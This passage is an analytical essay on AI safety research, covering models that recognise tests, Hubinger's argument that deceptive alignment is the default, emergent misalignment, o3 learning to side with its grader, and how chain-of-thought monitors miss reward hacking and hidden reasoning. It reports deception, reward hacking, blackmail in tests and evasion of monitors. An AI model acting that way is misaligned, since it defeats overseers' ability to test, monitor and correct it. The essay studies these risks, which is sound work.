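An average can also hide sudden changes in a particular ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, though the two models are only about 12 points apart on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent, but it had been out for less than seven weeks when Fable 5 appeared. If skill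 at breaking into computers or deceiving people rose like this, developers would have little time to study a moderately dangerous model before they had a very dangerous one.

The index can also mislead in the other direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

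Drexler made an exception to his argument for the case where computers are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman performance and only the software is missing. A better program could then cause change faster than any before. He thought this was close to the actual situation because he estimated that an affordable computer could already match the brain. He hoped that caution and an understanding of what developers would know by then could still prevent unsafe use.

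### Whether failures show

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks. The chance that 1,000 tests will all miss it is

$$0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.90.$$

A model that goes wrong about once in 10,000 tasks might do a million tasks a day after release, and so go wrong about a hundred times a day. Wide use of weaker systems therefore exposes failures that testing misses, if someone notices them. This can take time. Philadelphia's police, for example, learned of Claude's false murder tip more than two months after it arrived.

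A harder problem is that AI models, unlike aircraft, can often recognise a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during one. It may also behave worse in a test, because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Because the models were asked, these results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted. In 2025,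 though, Anthropic had found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and could distinguish test prompts from real ones using each model's internal activity.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Developers with access to a model's internals can therefore partly get round the problem.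 Outside examiners often lack this access, and one declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Some failures are still visible. Reward hacking often shows up in tests, including in tests where the model could easily have guessed it was being watched. The failures most likely to stay hidden are those a model has some reason to conceal, and a clean test result is weak evidence that it has no such failures.

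### Whether lessons carry over

In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument against relying on experience with weaker systems. He argued that at some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. People can learn from every system below that level, but nobody would survive to learn from a fatal mistake with the first system above it. He concludes that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". He thinks the problem is solvable, and guesses that people would solve it within a hundred years if they had unlimited tries.

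Developers can't train a model directly on dangerous situations, because its actions could kill the people who are supposed to score them. They have to train it in situations where it can't do harm and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, and a problem that developers fixed earlier may return in a new form.

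Other problems, such as a model deliberately looking better behaved than it is, may not appear early. If this deception first appears midway through the sequence of problems that come with superintelligence, about half of those problems will first arise in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the deadly ones, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on much stronger systems.

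Nate Soares wrote in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that, for some parts of the design, people will have to rely on a theory of how minds work, and that theory has to work the first time they use it with high stakes.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejected the claim that they can't learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand, and he accused Yudkowsky of often treating the two claims as one. Yudkowsky concedes in *AGI Ruin* that weaker systems will supply "all sorts of information". They disagree about how much of that information will still apply to more powerful systems.

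Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives the moon landing as a case where people got something complicated right the first time by practising in less risky situations that were similar enough to learn from. Apollo 10, for example, flew the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface two months before Apollo 11 touched down. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that people may get no such rehearsal, perhaps because the AI would be working against their attempts to learn about it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo programme and that there has been little evidence to rule this out.

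Carlsmith also asked whether a first critical try has to happen. If no single AI could ever take over the world, people wouldn't be relying on the good intentions of any one system. He thinks this is worth working towards, by spreading power widely and improving defences. But restraining one very capable AI may require using others, and then people would be relying on the whole group not to join forces. He expects this reliance on the group to be hard to avoid if development continues.

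Lessons about reward hacking have carried over fairly well from games to chatbots and reasoning models, although developers needed different remedies each time. But developers can't learn from weaker systems what an AI would do with a real chance of taking power, because weaker systems don't have that chance. Researchers can simulate one, as Anthropic did in its blackmail test at a fictional company, but a model may recognize the test, and newer models are better at this. If failures become harder to see as a result, developers will also find it harder to check whether the lessons carry over.

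### Whether developers act

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that developers could often learn enough from low-risk situations but wouldn't without a huge effort. Drexler was more hopeful. He pointed out that companies want low error rates and consistent performance, so they track failures anyway, and he expected safety researchers to be advising them. But he limited this to "responsible" developers, and he acknowledged that companies might study a peculiarity and then tolerate it.

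*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) is about that kind of tolerance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger* to describe how an organisation comes to regard a breach of its safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. This can happen even when nobody involved is reckless or dishonest.

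For years before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in freezing weather the next morning. The launch had already been delayed several times, and the engineers now had to prove that it was unsafe. They lost the argument, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

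The shuttle had flown 24 times before that. If the chance of disaster on each flight was 1 in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

$$0.96^{24}\approx 0.38.$$

A perfect record over that many flights was therefore quite compatible with a very dangerous machine.

*Challenger* met three of the four conditions. The small failures came first, people saw them, and they involved the part that later failed. The Boeing 737 MAX is worse for Drexler's argument because the warning was itself a disaster. Software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor caused a crash in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis for which the US aviation regulator was nominally responsible.

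Barkett and colleagues see similar pressures in AI. Companies are racing each other, they treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe, and they write and enforce many of the rules meant to restrain them. Warnings from safety teams may not reach the people who decide on releases. Gradual progress could make this worse, since each model is only a little more capable than one that caused no disaster.

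Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". When a company revises its safety policy, it may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell which, they suggest checking whether revisions follow rivals' moves, which would indicate drift, or new safety findings, which would indicate learning. They leave this comparison for later research.

AI companies have changed course after some failures. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after the incidents on real websites. These were real corrections, but they required fairly little sacrifice, since OpenAI could go back to an earlier version of the model and Anthropic could keep selling Claude. They are weak evidence of what a company would do if the remedy meant holding back its best model for six months while competitors released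 theirs, which is closer to the choice NASA faced.

### What a risk assessor may assume

Each condition can hold or fail, which gives 16 combinations, but many have the same practical result. For instance, if developers ignore what they learn from earlier systems, it makes little difference how much those systems could have taught them.

| Conditions | What an assessor may assume about future developers |
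|---|---|
| Developers don't act on failures, whatever else is true | Their practice will be about as safe as it is now, unless outsiders force a change |
| Developers act, but serious failures stay hidden | They will fix what they can see and be overconfident about the rest |
| Developers act and failures show, but lessons don't carry over | They will understand weaker systems well, and will need an untested theory or strict limits on what stronger ones can do |
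| Only gradual progress is missing | They will know what people knew just before the jump |
| All four conditions hold | They will know the main ways such systems fail and will have tried remedies |

Even when lessons from weaker systems don't carry over to stronger ones, gradual progress still helps a little, because developers can see how poorly each generation's lessons worked on the next.

An assessor who gives each of the four conditions an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four hold at only about 41 per cent ($0.8^4$). The conditions aren't independent, though, since a race between companies would both shorten the time for study and make it harder to act on the results.

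How much progress in understanding an assessor should assume also depends on the danger. Cheating on programming tasks is common, visible and expensive for customers, so an assessor can reasonably expect developers of more advanced systems to understand it much better than anyone does today. But a capable system would have reason to hide a plan to seize power, and no earlier system would have had the same opportunity to carry one out. An assessor should therefore assume progress on this danger only if there is specific evidence of it, such as a method of reading a model's goals that has already exposed hidden ones.

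## Path dependence within the training of one model

Developers can't yet read a model's goals directly, so they infer them from the model's behavior and training. If goals depend on the order in which a model learns things, two models that learn the same things in different orders could end up with different goals, and a developer might prevent a bad goal by intervening early in training. If order makes no difference, early intervention would achieve little, but a developer could predict the model's goals from its training data and architecture.

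### Deceptive alignment on two assumptions

Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* centres on this question. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal from its developers' and behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal. During training it acts just like a model that shares its developers' aims, so its score can't be used to tell the two apart.

Which kind a developer gets depends on the training process's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. Suppose a network learns to tell red shapes of one type from blue shapes of another. It could have learned to sort by colour or by shape, and swapping the colours shows which. Hubinger reported that it always turns out to have learned colour.

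Researchers understood these biases poorly, so Hubinger worked through two cases. With high path dependence, similar training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each model learned early. With low path dependence, they all end in roughly the same place, which he took to be the simplest solution that fits the data. In both cases he assumed that training is so demanding that only a model with a full understanding of what its developers want can do well. Three kinds of model would qualify:

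- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own.
- A corrigibly aligned model wants to find out what the developers want and do it, much as Martin Luther studied the Bible in order to follow it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and plays along for now. Hubinger compared it to Blaise Pascal, who thought it prudent to follow the Bible in case there was a hell.

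If path dependence is high, one has to ask how training would reach each kind of model and how much each step would improve the score. Hubinger started with a model that has learned what he called proxies, or rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, in one experiment, the coin in a video game was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Further training improves both the model's proxies and its knowledge of the world, and the model eventually learns that it is in training.

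To become internally aligned, the model would need perfect proxies before it learned about its training. Hubinger thought this very unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy raises the score by less than the last, and most of the early gains come from learning about the world.

To become corrigibly aligned, the model would have to replace its proxies with a pointer to its own knowledge of what the developers want. This pointer is hard to get right because it may sometimes pick out the wrong thing, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother but may follow a person. Training would have to correct many such errors one at a time.

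Extending a model's proxy goals into the distant future is the one small change needed to make it deceptively aligned. If a model's goal is to collect coins indefinitely and it has learned that it is in training, it can infer that doing what its developers want now will get it more coins later. Its score rises at once because using everything it has learned about their wishes now serves its goal. After that, it would score the same if its goal were to collect stamps, so training doesn't push it to change its goal. Hubinger considered this the easiest of the three routes.

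With low path dependence, the route training takes doesn't matter, so one can compare the finished models. Hubinger imagined each model as having knowledge of the world, a way of planning and a goal. All three kinds of model need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so the simplest is the one whose goal is simplest to describe. An internally aligned model has to contain a full description of what people want, whereas a deceptive one needs only a goal such as "coins".

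Computer scientists measure the length of a description in bits. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a model, and $L$ is the length of the shortest suitable goal, then

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})}=2^{\,L_{\text{aligned}}-L_{\text{deceptive}}}$$

A gap of 10 bits would make deception about 1,000 times as likely. Hubinger didn't know how big the gap was, but he thought developers might be able to overcome 10 bits with fairly simple measures, and that 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

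A preference for fast models would favour honest ones, since a deceptive model has to spend time reasoning from its own goal to the developers' goal. But Hubinger expected developers to move away from such a preference, and pointed to experiments in which the smallest network that could fit its training data did worst on new data.

He concluded that deceptive alignment is the default result in both cases. Developers would therefore have to change the biases of training, because punishing bad behaviour can't remove a model that behaves perfectly while it is being watched.

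The two cases agree partly because both rest on the assumptions that a model has a distinct goal, that the goal can be long-term, and that the model fully understands its training. The comparison of descriptions is also less one-sided than it looks, because a deceptive model must find out what its developers want before it can pretend to want it too, and so may need much the same pointer as a corrigible model. Hubinger answered that a deceptive model can work this out as it goes instead of storing it, but nobody has measured how many bits that would save.

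Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also considers the order in which a model learns things, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Wheaton argues that pretraining on text teaches a language model what people want before later training gives it any long-term goals. When those goals form, the model already understands the goal its developers intend, so training can direct it toward that goal. Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone wouldn't make a model deceptive, because predicting text is such a simple objective, and he was more worried about training for human approval. He and Wheaton therefore differ mainly over what later training does to a model that already understands its developers.

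### What researchers would have to measure

Later in 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger wrote *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, which defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. This is looser than Page's definition. They listed eight properties that researchers could measure, such as whether models fall into distinct groups and whether structures learned early survive to the end of training. Most of these properties concern either how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one or how well one training run predicts another with slightly different settings.

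If a model's character forms early in training and lasts, developers can test the model halfway through, when it is less able to deceive them, and expect the result to hold. But two companies using nearly the same training recipe might then get models with different characters. If later training erases early habits, a halfway test is of little use, but one company's finished model is a good guide to another's.

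Hebbar and Hubinger also described a case in which several runs settle into different and apparently stable patterns, but late in training they all learn something that replaces those patterns. This would mislead a developer who tests the models halfway through. The two researchers wondered whether general reasoning ability might replace earlier patterns in this way.

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of "grokking", in which a small network trained on arithmetic appears to learn nothing general for a long time and then finds exactly the right method. But a reader of the joint post argued that the degree of path dependence probably varies between training processes, and that developers could treat it as a design choice. That seems right, and later evidence supports it.

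Two trained models can differ for at least three reasons. Chance affects the starting weights and the shuffling of examples. Developers may have run the stages of training in a different order. The content of the training data may also have differed, which would produce different models even if training were not path dependent.

### Chance differences between runs

The best-known evidence on the role of chance in training comes from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

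McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to detect a common shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On pairs of this kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent. The copies were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories, so chance mattered most where the training data did not determine which rule to learn.

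Later work found that the copies had learned distinct strategies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used grammar and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate "basins", regions of possible weights where the error is low. The error was higher between these basins, so a small adjustment would be unlikely to turn one kind of copy into the other.

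Chance doesn't always matter this much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. After adjusting for the chance selection of test examples, the standard deviation in error between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so the larger model had about 100 times the variance.

These experiments tested grammar and similar skills, and nobody knows whether goals vary as much. Finding out for a leading model would be extremely expensive. Repeating the pretraining of DeepSeek's base model 100 times, for instance, would take about 280 million hours of chip time. Everyone who uses a released model runs the same weights, so a test of those weights applies to every user. But if a company retrains the model from scratch, even with the same recipe, it can't assume the old test results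 still hold.

### What the training data contains

Training on a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

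In a comparison run, users asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned what sort of assistant would secretly write bad code, something the code alone did not convey. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which individually harmless biographical facts also produced broad misalignment. A filter that checks each example for harmful content would miss such data.

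Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas they weren't trained on, and the gains persisted despite attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

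Developers can also choose what text about AI a model is trained on. Anthropic suspects that stories about evil AI taught Claude to blackmail people, but this is hard to check on a finished model because nobody can remove the stories from its training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened these differences but did not remove them.

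If developers know what causes a fault, they can look for the same cause elsewhere. In September 2026 Ai2, the institute that makes the open Olmo models, described how the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data. If only the content of the training data mattered, a company could test one model and trust another trained on the same data. But the insecure-code experiment also implies that a customer who fine-tunes a tested model on a few thousand narrow examples may end up with a model that the test no longer describes.

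### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores the model's attempts. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers worked with OpenAI on versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used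 training documents because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or suspect a test.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies broke it:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards finishing})-P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

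The gap was $0.40-0.24=0.16$ for an early version of o3 and $0.87-0.09=0.78$ for a late version. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely become more obedient to authority in general. They repeated the exercise with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and gave different authorities conflicting preferences. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

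This is good evidence that the run changed what the model responded to, but it comes from a single run. In a December blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, using versions published before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or the effect may depend on the tasks.

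The result also doesn't establish deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and that their measure doesn't distinguish between these motives. Hubinger had thought it unlikely that a model would care about reward itself. If some models do, his three kinds of model leave out a fourth, which would follow the grader closely without any long-term plan.

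In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research examined why such traits spread. They introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

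For example, suppose a run has room for 1,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task has about 100 chances to earn a reward if the attempts are spread over 10 kinds, but only about 10 chances if they are spread over 100. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 1,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out rare.

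This is awkward for developers because varying the training environment is also the usual way to correct bad proxies. For example, moving the coin around the level teaches an agent to look for the coin instead of running right. But it doesn't correct an agent that tries to do whatever the grader rewards, because that agent will also look for the coin.

### The order of the stages

Højmark and colleagues compared a model with more reinforcement learning to one with less. This comparison doesn't test the effect of putting the same training stages in a different order, for which there is less evidence.

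In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI found that small models pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on a lot of Python code could do worse than models trained only on Python. They called this "ossification" because the early training seemed to make the weights less able to adapt.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour after training on example answers predicted its behaviour after reinforcement learning, the next and final stage. But reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behaviour was. Predictions were better when based on both how common a behaviour was at the start of reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it. The report compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs, using a learning constant fitted to only one of them.

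Its equation comes from population genetics. If $p$ is the share of attempts that show a behaviour, $L$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, $g$ is the advantage in reward and $c$ is a constant of the training recipe, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

A rare behaviour spreads slowly because the model seldom tries it, so training has few chances to reward it. If $g$ stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10 per cent. An earlier training stage that made cheating rare could therefore delay its spread considerably, even if the reward favours cheating.

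Under this equation, though, any behaviour that earns more reward eventually takes over, unless the model never tries it. In Page's terms, history affects the result at any given moment but not the long-run result. Developers stop training well before it reaches that long-run result, so the starting point may still determine what the released model is like.

Hubinger gave a reason why the order of training might have a more lasting effect. Training against deception before a model becomes deceptive may steer its goals. He expected the same training, if done afterwards, mostly to make the model more careful about when to act on its goals, because that takes a smaller change than replacing them. Later training could therefore hide the problem.

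To test whether training order matters, researchers would need to train several models in each order on the same data, then check whether models trained in different orders differ more than models trained in the same order. They would need several runs in each order to distinguish an effect of order from chance, and the same data in both groups to distinguish it from an effect of content.

Until someone does this with goals, a developer who tests a model and then adds another stage of training has to judge how far the results still apply. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to hope that early measurements can predict later ones within a single stage. Across 13 models and 10 training methods, most of the improvement in reasoning came from a change to the weights in one main direction, and that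 change grew steadily enough to predict from early in the run. But the study measured reasoning, and whom a model sides with may not change so smoothly. The early version of o3 gave little sign of how strongly the late version would side with its grader, so developers would have needed to repeat the test as training went on.

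## Readable reasoning as a safeguard that depends on training methods

The kind of reinforcement learning that made o3 side with its grader also teaches models to work through problems in writing. People can read that writing, and a second AI model, called a monitor, can read far more of it and flag anything suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

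Written reasoning became a safeguard by accident, since researchers developed it to get better answers. Pretraining on human text taught language models to use words much as people do, and researchers then noticed that models answered better when told to think out loud. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that results in mid-2023 gave his team confidence that it could train models to reason this way on a large scale. DeepMind's Go programs had also learned by reinforcement, but they did not reason in words, so nobody could read their plans.

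### Why hard problems end up in the text

The best-known account of this safeguard is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the main AI companies and several outside groups. The paper traces the safeguard to the design of the transformer, which passes each token up through a fixed number of layers. Information can move from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return from a higher layer to a lower one only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

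Suppose each layer can do one step of a calculation. A network with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can then do at most

$$L\,(T+1)$$

steps in sequence. With 100 layers, a calculation that needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, requires at least 9 written tokens. In practice it would take many more, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry only about 17 bits of information.

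Unlike transformers, the recurrent networks that preceded them could continue a long calculation without writing it out, because they passed an internal state from each word to the next. Transformers replaced these networks partly because transformers ran better on graphics chips, so the readability of AI reasoning is partly a side effect of the hardware.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish text that a model needs from text that it merely tends to write. A model may write out the steps when adding 17 and 25, but it could answer without them. On a long enough problem, it would fail without the text. The difference matters because a model can stop writing out its steps without performing worse, unless the task requires them.

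Even text that a model needs may not reveal everything relevant. Some of the reasoning could stay inside the network while the written part looks harmless. Words could also take on meanings that human readers don't share, though habits learned from human text make this unlikely by default. It is also unclear whether the worst actions require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially sabotage and other acts that involve planning ahead. They expect more exceptions as people trust AI with high-stakes tasks, where a single bad decision may cause serious harm.

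### What could end it

Reasoning models are fairly candid in their chains of thought because developers have mostly based rewards on the final answer, not the reasoning. Models that cheated on a task have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. An ordinary chatbot's step-by-step explanation is less trustworthy because its training rewards everything it writes for looking helpful and harmless.

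But rewarding only the answer has its own risk. Earlier training relied on text that people had written or rated, which kept models' output close to ordinary language. A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the reasoning is legible, so Korbak and colleagues warned that much more reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift from readable English.

Developers could also make the reasoning text less reliable as a safeguard by rewarding text that is shorter, tidier or free of offensive remarks. If they penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to omit the intention rather than to stop cheating. Developers therefore have to leave the faults they find in the text alone and correct the behaviour some other way. Training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues declined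 to recommend that companies show the full text to users, because embarrassing passages would create pressure to make it look safe.

The last threat they described is a change in architecture. A network that can reason at length in its internal numbers would not need to write its reasoning out in words.

### How much the text leaves out

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that allowed reward hacking. The models learned to exploit the hacks in more than 99 per cent of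 cases, but on most of the tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent.

These numbers show that a chain of thought with no sign of a problem is weak evidence that the model's reasoning had none. They are less informative about hard tasks, because a model can copy a hinted answer with almost no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues criticised such tests for not distinguishing what models need to write out to solve a task from what they tend to write out.

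Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for contradictions in ordinary answers. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument both times. Models trained to reason gave fewer unfaithful explanations than others, but still gave some. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that also found reasoning models substantially more faithful, though that comparison used only one type of hint.

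Researchers also cut a chain of thought short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that text. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where models needed the text and a monitor still couldn't tell from it what had influenced them. The experiments covered harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion weights, so the rate of such cases could be quite different for serious misbehaviour in leading models.

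For safety, a complete record of the model's reasoning matters less than whether a monitor can draw the right conclusion from an incomplete one. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures this directly. A monitor reads about a model's work and answers a question, such as whether a hint affected the answer or whether the model cheated. Its score is

$$\text{share of real cases caught}\times\text{share of innocent cases cleared}.$$

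OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears, so a monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

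### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test that pairs ordinary exam questions with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lower case. Models were still bad at following these instructions. This was reassuring because a model that can't control how it writes its reasoning, even when asked, is less likely to be presenting a tidied version of it.

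Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". On the same kind of test, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

A model with greater control doesn't necessarily misuse it, and most of the fall in monitorability occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap between Astra and its predecessor mostly closed. One exception was a set of health questions in which adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. However, Astra disclosed the influence in its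 final answers more often than the older model did.

Astra could write out less of its reasoning because it could do more without writing. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes. Earlier models therefore had to write out their working for a 20-minute problem, but Astra does not. Astra presumably still has to for problems that would take the student several hours, though nobody knows how well minutes of mathematics correspond to the difficulty of other tasks, such as planning a deception.

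Other developers report smaller changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what three companies had published by mid-October. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but described its reasoning as legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Argon had no more control over its reasoning text than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so these results can't show whose models are easiest to monitor.

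OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning increased as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and a better model might have a perplexity of 6. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking lower perplexity to this ability.

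This last finding is the most troubling because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Korbak and colleagues focused on choices a developer might avoid, such as grading the written reasoning. If better prediction alone lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, ordinary progress gradually weakens the safeguard. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales up.

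### Whether leading models reason without words

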